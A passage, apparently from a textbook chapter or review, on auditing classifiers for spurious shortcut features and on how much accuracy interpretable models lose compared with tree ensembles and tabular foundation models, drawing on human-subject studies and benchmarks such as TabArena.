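Once an auditor suspects a feature, the best evidence comes from changing or removing it and seeing what the black box does. Liu and Yang's study shows why suspicions need to be tested. They planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 models, and GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. (A script written by researchers who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found all 24.) But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test on the model concerned. Most of the failures described real but small jumps in the predictions, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model.

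Queries alone may be enough to build a surrogate. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates for two neural networks had an average R² of 0.947 when it could only query the networks, and 0.951 when it also had access to their weights.

A test on the model can show that it relies on a feature, but not whether the feature is core or spurious. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs.

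Changing one feature can also create a case unlike anything in the training data, such as a 25-year-old applicant with 20 years in the job. The black box's output for such a case may have little bearing on how it classifies real applicants.

### Images, sound and internal representations

In a recording, each raw input is the air pressure at one instant, so no single number corresponds to wind or laughter. Auditors can instead compare recordings with and without the suspected sound. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) trained networks on five kinds of sound. In one version of the data, every clip of the target sound also contained a second sound that was absent from the other classes. The table shows the average of each network's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

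| Target and second sound | Trained with second sound: tested with it / without it | Trained without second sound: tested with it / without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.86 |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.83 |

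Four of the five networks trained with a second sound did significantly worse without it. The dog network did not, and there is no sign that it used the clocks, even though a logistic regression with an input for "clock" would have separated the dogs perfectly.

Bolaños and colleagues attribute the drops to the missing sound, but the target clips were different recordings and may also have differed in difficulty. The network that never trained on wind also scored 0.08 lower on the bird clips without wind, so nearly half of the 0.18 drop for birds may not come from a shortcut. For liquids, the network trained without speech did equally well on both sets, which makes that result much more convincing.

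Auditors can test whether an image classifier relies on a region by covering it. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) choose which regions to cover by comparing heat maps from three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict a sensitive attribute, and one trained on data balanced for that attribute. Covering or suppressing the regions linked to the real task made the classifier much less accurate, which suggests that the method had found evidence the classifier uses. But the auditor has to choose the attribute in advance and have labels for it. A covered patch also makes the image unusual, so the auditor should check that covering a random patch of the same size reduces accuracy less.

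Another approach is to train a linear classifier, often called a probe, on the numbers that a network computes internally, such as a language model's representation of a sentence. A probe can show that these numbers contain a piece of information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a network for X-rays computes two numbers, one that tracks signs of pneumonia and one that tracks the hospital, and its last layer uses only the first. A probe could identify the hospital perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would not alter any diagnosis. If a probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be present in a form that a linear model can't extract.

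If we train the linear classifier to predict the diagnosis instead, its weights are as hard to interpret as those of any linear model on embeddings. Some networks avoid this by scoring named concepts, such as "metal token", and predicting from those scores. A large weight on "metal token" is easy to recognise as a problem. However, somebody has to think of the concept and label examples of it, and Achara and colleagues note that such methods are less useful when the shortcut is unknown. The score also comes from a network, which may respond to any bright object near the patient's shoulder.

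Bolaños and colleagues tried to generate the names automatically. They silenced short segments of each clip to find the ones that most affected the classifier's output, then asked six audio-language models to describe the clip with only those segments kept. A text model grouped the descriptions into concepts, and the researchers kept those on which at least three of the six models agreed. This method correctly named laughter and speech as the shortcuts for applause, cars and liquids. But the models also described applause as an "explosion" and a small dog as "sneezing", and for the birds they reported only a "continuous sound", which an auditor would have to listen to the clips to identify as wind.

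## Whether people notice what an interpretable model shows

Anyone who reads the model can see the weight of 4.6 on the source tag, but they still have to realise that a supplier's code shouldn't decide whether a story is about sport. While the form of the model mainly determines whether a shortcut is visible, recognising it depends on the reader, so only experiments with readers can show how often people do. The results of these experiments are mostly discouraging, though few of the experiments asked people to do what an auditor does.

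### Correcting a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were almost always the same for everyone, so differences in the estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

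The model had a flaw visible in its coefficients. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A participant who saw the coefficient could work out that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. Yet in three of the four experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who didn't. The last column of the table converts the reported test statistics into standard deviations.

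| Experiment | People compared | How much less people corrected the price if they saw the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.2 |
| 2. Prices cut to a tenth | 598 | 0.3 |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.0 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.4 |
| 4. Warning that the apartment was unusual | 403 | 0.0 |

These effects are modest. With a gap of 0.4, if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who hadn't seen the coefficients would have made the larger correction about 60% of the time.

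Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients gave people so much information that they overlooked the unusual combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the coefficients guessed it well, so they had a figure that was too high in front of them when they made their estimate. The gap remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, but it disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination.

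This is consistent with the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The fourth experiment used only a two-input version of the model, so participants had very few numbers to read. Seeing how the model calculated the price may instead have made the price seem well founded, and the warning would have helped in that case too.

The task also differs from an audit because nobody asked the participants to look for faults in the model. They were laypeople pricing one apartment at a time, and the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments, so it made sense to follow it. The researchers did something closer to an audit. They read the coefficients, saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. So experts looking for a flaw found it in a coefficient that didn't help laypeople who were estimating prices.

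### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues set a task much closer to an audit. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and a tool for inspecting it. Six had an additive model, and the other five had an ensemble of trees with explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs.

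The researchers deliberately added faults to the census records that the models used to predict income. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people with high incomes. This is a form of leakage, because a recorded age of 38 became evidence of a high income. It caused a spike at age 38 in the models' predictions.

| Planted fault | People who noticed |
|---|---|
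| Spike at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges for hours worked | 3 of 11 |
| Education included twice | 3 of 11 |
| One kind of employer under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants noticed problems 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They did much better when a question raised the problem directly. When asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, 10 of the 11 participants saw the problem. This problem may be easier to spot, but the question about age asked only how age was related to income.

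Some people saw a planted fault and explained it away. One participant said of a spike at 38 in a plot, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot correctly showed what the model had learned, but this participant took it as evidence about the world.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. For about half, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who used the additive model read the plots more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about the data or the model, and they rated it no less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated it as ready.

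Of these experiments, this survey most directly compares an interpretable model with an explained black box. It suggests that making a plot easier to read doesn't make people much more likely to object to what it shows. Experience seemed to help more, since people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots better and gave lower deployment ratings.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

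People also struggle to recognise spurious features in post-hoc explanations of images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained each network to rely on a planted hospital tag, striped pattern or blurred background. To confirm this reliance, they added the signal to other images and required the network to switch its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. The normal networks used for comparison did so less than 10% of the time.

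Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it, but they often did so for normal networks too. Other heat maps similarly highlighted watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs, though the networks hadn't learned to use them. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. The maps showed the blur poorly, even when the researchers knew to look for it. On X-rays of hands, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag but at most 0.21 for the blur.

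The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Normal model: not warned / warned | Spurious model: not warned / warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
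| Heat maps | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

The only group that rejected the spurious model had received the warning and saw scores for how strongly the model responded to each concept on a list. That method works only if someone has thought to include the signal.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who hadn't been warned, but the median ratings are slightly more encouraging. Unwarned people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the spurious model a median rating one point below the normal model's, while those with no explanation gave both models the same median rating. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods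 when the signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective after all.

The experiment didn't include an interpretable model, so it can't show whether people would have done better with one. A blurred background would also be hard to find with a linear model, because no single pixel represents it.

### Doctors reading additive models

Doctors should be able to recognize implausible patterns in a medical model that data scientists may miss. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which twelve doctors at a German hospital reviewed eight plots from an additive model of deaths in intensive care. Four plots were curves for single inputs, and four were heat maps for pairs of inputs. The team that chose the plots judged that half of them contradicted medical knowledge.

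After watching a ten-minute video, the doctors correctly answered 83% of yes-or-no questions about the plots, such as whether 35 breaths a minute carried a lower risk than 30. Guessing on every question would give about 50%, so if they guessed only when they didn't know, they knew the answer about two-thirds of the time. They did about equally well on the plots that contradicted medical knowledge.

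The doctors then had to decide whether each plot should stay in the model. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Hegselmann and colleagues attribute this to different standards. Some doctors kept most of the plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge.

The low score means that the repaired model would depend heavily on who reviewed it. It doesn't show that the doctors missed the implausible patterns, because a doctor could recognise one and still keep the plot. The researchers had also found it difficult to decide which plots contradicted medical knowledge, just as legal experts often disagreed about which phrases leaked a tribunal's decision. The asthma pattern was unusually clear because it reversed a well-known risk.

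The number of plots in a model and their shapes also affect what people notice. The doctors complained about curves with many small spikes and heat maps with only faint patterns. They reviewed eight plots, but the whole model had 68, and some of them needed to be read together. For example, a standard score for how conscious a patient is and the separate scores that add up to it each had their own curve.

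### Understanding is not the same as finding faults

Many studies measure whether people understand a model or feel that they do. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared two kinds of interpretable model with two kinds of black box. One setting concerned students at risk of failing, and the other house prices. Participants had to predict a model's output for a particular student or house and name the input that mattered most to an output. Their performance did not differ significantly between interpretable models and black boxes.

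This was partly because people misread decision trees, often naming the input at the top as the most important whether or not it was. An auditor who does this could miss a spurious feature lower in the tree, such as a billing code that reveals the diagnosis at only one hospital.

*Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* tested five algorithms on four datasets. It found that the trade-off between a model's accuracy and how explainable people consider it varies with the task and is much less gradual than researchers usually assume. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood plots of input importance better than a display of the model's structure, although the structure contained complete information about the model.

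These results weaken the assumption that people will understand a model because it has a simple form. However, they provide little evidence about whether people notice spurious features. A participant who correctly predicts that a classifier will follow the source tag has understood the classifier, but may not see anything wrong with relying on the tag.

Confidence can also be a misleading sign of understanding. The 11 data scientists rated their understanding of the plots 5.6 out of 7 on average but missed most of the planted faults. In the larger survey, more confident participants read the plots more accurately, but only 1.9% of all participants could accurately explain the score axis on the plots for single inputs.

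### Language models as readers

A language model can review far more terms than a doctor has time for. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes early experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 interpreted graphs from interpretable models. The results were reasonably good, but the language models sometimes made things up, so the paper recommends treating their answers as suggestions.

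GPT-6 Astra found nearly every flaw that Liu and Yang had planted in their stroke models. It wasn't told about planted flaws, but it was asked to list each model's problems and any relationships that weren't standard medical knowledge. The participants pricing apartments weren't asked to look for problems like these. When GPT-6 Astra was run three separate times on the same stroke model, it either found the planted flaw every time or missed it every time. The doctors were much less consistent in deciding what to keep.

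The unexpected relationships GPT-6 Astra reported were less reliable. When Liu and Yang kept only those that also passed a statistical test on the training data, the share that held in later patients rose from 11% to 33%. The same filter gave 30% for relationships found by an ordinary regression scan, so most of the improvement came from checking the data, and the language model's medical knowledge added little. The study had no human auditors for comparison. GPT-6 Astra also queried the models instead of looking at their curves, so the study doesn't show whether language models find more faults when they can read an interpretable model directly.

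### Rejecting valid patterns

People asked to look for faults may reject patterns that are unusual but correct. The eight-input version of the apartment model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. The negative weight adjusted for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants may have taken it for a mistake. People can make the same error with suppressor variables.

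False alarms can outnumber real problems when few of a model's terms are spurious. Suppose a model has 50 terms, two of which are spurious, and a reviewer flags both of them along with 10% of the valid ones. About five of the seven flagged terms will be valid. Deleting all seven could make the model worse in the setting where it will be used, so it would be better to test them on data from that setting first.

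## How much accuracy is lost by giving up ensembles

Replacing an ensemble with an interpretable model may reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends mainly on which interpretable model is used. On ordinary tabular data, boosted additive models classify cases almost as accurately as tree ensembles, while linear models are clearly less accurate. But tree ensembles are no longer the most accurate black-box models for such data, so comparing against them may understate the loss.

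### How ensembles gain accuracy

Slight changes in the training data can change a decision tree completely. Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) removes much of this instability by growing a tree on each of many bootstrap samples of the training data and averaging the trees' predictions.

Suppose a tree's prediction for one patient has variance $\sigma^2$ across possible training samples, and the predictions of any two trees have correlation $\rho$. The average of $B$ trees then has variance

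$$\frac{1}{B^2}\left(B\sigma^2 + B(B-1)\rho\sigma^2\right) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{B}.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, averaging 100 trees reduces the variance from 1 to 0.307. Ten trees would reduce it to 0.37, and 1,000 trees only to 0.3007, because adding trees can't remove the variation they share. Random forests reduce this shared variation by considering only a few randomly chosen inputs at each branching point, which makes the trees less alike. If this lowered the correlation to 0.1 without changing the variance of each tree, 100 trees would have a variance of 0.109. In practice each tree also gets a little worse, so the net gain is smaller.

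Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that the trees have in common. If nearly all of them follow the source tag, their average will too.

Boosting instead trains each new tree to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and the model starts by predicting the average price, $300,000. If every new tree estimates the remaining error correctly and the program adds a tenth of that estimate to its prediction, the error shrinks from $100,000 to $90,000, then to $81,000, and to about $500 after 50 trees. For a classifier, the error is the label minus the predicted probability. If a patient with a predicted risk of 11% dies, the next tree's target for that patient is 0.89.

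Small trees added up in this way can represent patterns that none of them could alone. Adding more trees eventually fits noise in the training data too, so developers usually stop adding them when the error on held-out cases no longer falls.

### Why 500 readable trees are unreadable

A boosted ensemble of 500 trees with 31 leaves each has 15,500 leaves, and each of its predictions is the sum of 500 numbers, one from each tree. A person could read any one tree, but the 317th, for example, would show only how the program corrected the errors left by the first 316.

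A boosted additive model may contain just as many trees, but each tests only one input, so the program can merge all the trees for an input into one curve. If one tree adds 0.02 to the log-odds for patients over 70, another adds 0.01 for those over 50, and a third subtracts 0.005 for those over 80, they add up to a curve with four levels: 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.025. A thousand more trees for age would only change the steps of that curve. Merging doesn't help when the trees mix inputs. Trees that test five inputs combine into a five-dimensional table, which would have 100,000 cells if each input had ten ranges.

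Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even boosted additive models are often too complicated to check. The curves can be jagged, and the EBM that Koike tested includes five times as many pairs of inputs as inputs by default, so 20 inputs would produce 100 heat maps. Koike's alternative uses 15 heat maps, each showing a single smooth hill or dip. On three classification datasets, its AUC was at most 0.017 below that of an EBM with pairs, and on one of them it was slightly higher. On bicycle rentals, where the task is to predict a number, its typical error was 66 compared with 49 for the EBM, which shows that one readable model can be less accurate than another. Koike didn't test whether people find more problems in the simpler plots.

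### Is there a trade-off?

Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely disappears on structured data with meaningful features. The pneumonia records fit her view, since the additive model had a higher AUC on them than either ensemble.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) support her with a broader comparison in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. They tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This conclusion is fairly weak, because it means only that readable models aren't always less accurate. It would still be true if they were slightly less accurate on most datasets.

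Large comparisons of interpretable models can't show how much accuracy is lost by giving up ensembles unless they include black boxes. Billa and colleagues ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 79 of them for classification with two labels, but included no ensemble of ordinary trees or deep network. They found no stable ranking for classification. The EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly behind, while the scores of the others overlapped. They also tried to predict which method would do best on a dataset from properties such as its size and the balance of its labels. This worked for datasets where the task was to predict a number, but almost never for classification. A developer who wants the best readable classifier therefore has to try several.

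Logistic regression did better relative to the other methods when a single feature separated the two labels well. A leak such as a billing code often does this, so an auditor should be suspicious when logistic regression does surprisingly well.

The strongest evidence against Rudin comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets selected from 1,053 in earlier benchmarks. For most models, it tested 200 random settings as well as the default. It also averaged the predictions of several versions of the same model with different settings, which usually improved the results.

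They rank the models by Elo, a rating system from chess. If two models have ratings $R_1$ and $R_2$, the first should beat the second on this share of comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}.$$

LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, had a rating of 1532 after tuning and averaging, while linear models had 919. With that 613-point difference, LightGBM should beat linear models about 97% of the time. The EBM, rated 1292, should lose to LightGBM about 80% of the time but beat linear models about 90% of the time. It also rated higher than tuned random forests (1201), so at least one readable model outperformed a classic kind of ensemble.

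A 97% win rate doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, because Elo counts wins and ignores their size. A model with an AUC of 0.901 on every dataset would beat one with 0.900 every time, though hardly any hospital would notice the difference. The win rates are also estimated with a formula and depend on which other models are included. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the leaderboard from October 2026, when it had 99 entries. The same two kinds of model were then 423 points apart on the same 51 datasets, which corresponds to a win rate of 92%. The new entries probably account for most of the change.

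### The size of the gap

Cheng and colleagues also list separate results for the 38 classification datasets. The fourth column below shows the average percentage by which the error would fall if a developer switched to the best entry for each dataset. For datasets with two labels, the error is one minus the AUC. The last column uses these averages to estimate each model's AUC on a dataset where LightGBM's is 0.900.

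| Model, tuned and averaged where possible | Elo, all datasets | Elo, classification | Possible reduction in error | AUC if LightGBM has 0.900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1948 | 1929 | 4.1% | 0.916 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 1920 | 5.7% | 0.914 |
| LightGBM | 1411 | 1416 | 19.3% | 0.900 |
| EBM | 1254 | 1302 | 22.1% | 0.896 |
| Random forest | 1173 | 1185 | 25.0% | 0.892 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1070 | 32.1% | 0.881 |

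On classification, LightGBM should beat the EBM about 66% of the time, but the EBM's error is only about 3.5% larger. Linear models lose to LightGBM about 88% of the time, with an error about 19% larger. They do much worse at predicting numbers, where their rating of 435 lowers their overall rating.

Rudin is nearly right about additive models in classification when they are compared with ensembles of trees. She is right about linear models only if someone first improves the inputs or the task happens to suit a linear model.

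These gaps also show how much reviewers would have to achieve. In the earlier example, a black box got 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong. If wrong predictions rose by the same percentages as these errors, the EBM would get about 1,035 wrong and the linear model about 1,190. Assuming that reviewers catch none of the black box's mistakes, they would need to catch more than 3% of the EBM's or 16% of the linear model's to end up with fewer uncaught errors. (This is only a rough guide, because AUC measures ranking and doesn't count wrong predictions.)

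Even with default settings, TabArena normally trains eight copies of each model, including the readable ones, on different parts of the training data and averages their predictions. An average of eight logistic regressions is not quite a logistic regression, but a developer could average their coefficients, or the curves of eight EBMs, and get a readable model with nearly the same predictions. The benchmark doesn't include single decision trees or rule lists, so it doesn't show how much accuracy those lose.

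### Tabular foundation models

LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, at the top of the table, are tabular foundation models. Developers train each one, a large neural network, in advance, and users apply it to new datasets without further training. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version. The researchers generated synthetic tables by sampling random causal graphs and computing the columns from them. They then trained a network with about 409 million parameters to predict the labels of some rows in each table, given the other rows and their labels.

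To use the network, a hospital gives it a table of past patients with known outcomes, along with the new patients. The network compares values within each column and across each row, and condenses every row into a list of 1,024 numbers. It then compares each new patient with the past patients through 24 more layers and outputs a prediction. None of this changes the network's parameters. Kong and colleagues reported that TabFM ranked first among models of this kind without tuning, but by October it was sixth on the overall leaderboard.

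LimiX-2 should beat the EBM, a readable additive model, in about 97% of classification comparisons, and the EBM's error is about 23% larger. Choosing an additive model therefore loses more accuracy now than it did when tree ensembles were the best alternative.

Foundation models are also harder to inspect than tree ensembles. An ensemble contains tests and cutoffs learned from the hospital's records. A foundation model has no separate rule to read for those records, only the general network and the table itself. Spurious features can still mislead it, since it infers how to predict from the labelled rows, and Cheng and colleagues warn that faulty or shifted rows can make its predictions worse without any visible sign. Ablation is easier, though, because an auditor can delete a column and run the network again without retraining.

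In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) try to get some of this accuracy from a linear model. They fit one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole training set. For each new case, they use the foundation model to find similar training cases and fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The final prediction is the sum of the two linear models, so its weights describe exactly how the inputs produce the score. Over 386 evaluations, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model it used, and it beat CatBoost, another boosting program, in 266.

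But each case has its own linear model, so 1,000 patients have 1,000 sets of weights. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't explain how inputs affect the choice of similar cases. Suppose the foundation model picks only patients from the same hospital. The hospital never varies within that group, so the linear model gives it no weight, and any remaining effect of the hospital becomes part of the model's constant. A doctor reading the weights could miss part of the hospital's influence.

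### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tune their models differently. In the 2025 results, LightGBM and the EBM had almost the same rating with default settings (1206 and 1202), but tuning and averaging added 326 points to LightGBM's rating and only 90 to the EBM's. A study that uses default settings will therefore tend to find no trade-off. Koike, for example, didn't tune XGBoost (a boosting program) or the neural network, and neither had a higher AUC than the EBM with pairs on any of the three classification datasets.

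Small datasets also make models look equally good, because chance hides the differences. One of Koike's datasets covers 712 Titanic passengers, and the AUC of logistic regression had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across parts of it. That is far more than the difference of 0.003 between logistic regression and the better of the two black boxes. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets with fewer than 500 training cases.

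Preparing the inputs can help a linear model more than changing the algorithm. A linear model can't represent the rush-hour peaks in bicycle rentals if its inputs are just the hour and the type of day, but a developer who knows about commuting can add a column for rush hours. Benchmarks usually don't include this work, and Erickson and colleagues note that doing it could change their ranking. Extra features can help even the strongest models. When Kong and colleagues had a language model design them for each dataset, TabFM's classification rating rose from 1769 to 1941. They didn't try the same features with linear models, so their results don't show whether the gap between linear models and TabFM would have narrowed.

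This is close to Rudin's point about the New York power grid. Her claim and a benchmark result can both be right, because her claim is about projects in which people look at a model, improve the data and retrain, while a benchmark measures accuracy on the data as it is.

The choice of metric probably doesn't explain why the methods Billa and colleagues compared did about equally well. They mainly used the F1 score, which can hide differences because it changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold between the two labels. A model gets the same F1 score whether it assigns a sick patient a risk of 51% or 99%, whereas AUC depends on how the model ranks all the patients. But they also checked the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and again found no clear ranking of the methods.

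### The Rashomon set

Benchmarks compare the models that particular programs happen to find. Rudin's theoretical argument is about whether an accurate simple model exists at all. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all trees up to a certain size, and let $\hat{L}(f)$ be the error of model $f$ on the training data. For a margin $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \epsilon) = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{L}(g) + \epsilon \right\}.$$

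If the best model has an error of 10% and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an error of at most 11%. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argue that if the Rashomon set, the models nearly as good as the best one, is a large enough share of a complicated class of models, it probably contains a simple model. Suppose one in every 1,000 models in the class is in the Rashomon set, and 5,000 models in the class are simple enough to read. If those 5,000 are a random sample of the class, the chance that at least one is in the Rashomon set is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%.

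They also argue that noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets. Suppose chance reverses 30% of the labels. A model with an error of $e$ on the original labels then has an error of

$$0.3 + 0.4e$$

on the noisy ones. Two models with errors of 5% and 10% now have 32% and 34%, so the difference shrinks from five points to two, and more models fall within any fixed margin. The noise also makes each measurement less certain. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of a model's measured error rises from about 0.7 points to 1.5 for the better model. In Semenova and colleagues' account, this extra variation makes complicated models fit chance patterns, so developers who check their models on held-back cases move to simpler classes. In simpler classes, near-best models tend to make up a larger share.

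The argument assumes that simple models are spread widely enough through the larger class, which may not be true if the real pattern is complicated. It also assumes that the noise affects labels more or less regardless of the inputs, and that the dataset is small enough for noise to matter, since a difference of two points is easy to detect with 100,000 test cases. The real loss of accuracy also depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcome is partly random, the simple model really is only two points worse. But if clerks recorded 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the simple model is still five points worse at predicting what happens to patients, even though it scores only two points worse against the records.

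The arrest records from Broward County fit the theory well, since a list of three rules did as well on them as a random forest. It is harder to reconcile the theory with Erickson and colleagues' finding that foundation models did especially well on smaller datasets, where complicated models should have had the least to gain. One likely reason is that a foundation model has learned from other tables how data usually behave, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small one. The theory could still be right, because it is only that a good simple model probably exists, and the programs in the benchmark may have failed to find it.

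### Equally accurate models with different features

A large Rashomon set can also complicate audits, because models with similar accuracy can behave quite differently. Two models with an error of 10% can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they never make the same mistake, and on 18% if their mistakes are independent. Models that differ this much can easily rely on different features. For example, Chang and colleagues' additive models of the arrest data had nearly the same AUC but gave race very different effects.

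An auditor is more likely to find a model that avoids a suspicious input when the models in the set vary more, but can then learn less about the other models from reading any one of them.

The search fails if no other input can replace the spurious one in the training data. In the sports and business example, the search would not find a model based on the core cue alone. It might instead find one that uses the supplier's name in place of the tag, which would be just as misleading.

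### When the gap comes from the test data

Giving up an ensemble may lower accuracy on ordinary test data without making the classifier worse at the intended task. Spurious features such as the source tag help predict the labels in ordinary test data, and an ensemble may score higher partly because it is better at finding them.

Suppose two hospitals used red and blue stickers in opposite ways, a pattern that a logistic regression misses. An ensemble beats the logistic regression by six points at these hospitals. If covering the stickers and retraining both models cuts the lead to two points, then four of the six points came from a feature that would be useless at a third hospital. Verma's audit of fake news shows how this can happen in practice, since DistilBERT beat the linear model on the random split but did worse than it on new subjects.

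But a spurious feature can also hide an ensemble's advantage. If both models rely on the source tag, both score 99%. Without the tag, the ensemble might use the vocabulary better and score higher. Sometimes removing a suspected feature makes little difference, as when the tribunal model lost less than a point after retraining without the phrases that seemed to leak the outcome.

Benchmarks with random splits can't reveal any of this. Erickson and colleagues kept only datasets for which a random split is appropriate. They rejected 68 that met all their other criteria but needed a split by time or group, and they criticise earlier benchmarks for splitting such data at random. If visits by the same patient are in both the training and test sets, a flexible model may identify the patient from an unusual combination of values. A linear model is less able to do this, so the flexible model gains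 an advantage that it would lose with new patients.

BeyondArena, a newer benchmark whose results Cheng and colleagues also report, includes splits by time and by group. On its 98 classification datasets, LightGBM has a rating of 1143, random forests 962 and linear models 949. LightGBM should therefore beat linear models about 75% of the time, compared with 88% on TabArena, and random forests are hardly better than linear models. We would expect this if part of the usual gap came from patterns that don't carry over to new groups or later dates. But BeyondArena also uses different datasets from TabArena, and many of its splits are random, so the comparison is only suggestive. A hospital can get better evidence by testing both models on patients from another hospital, then removing the suspicious inputs from each, retraining and testing again.
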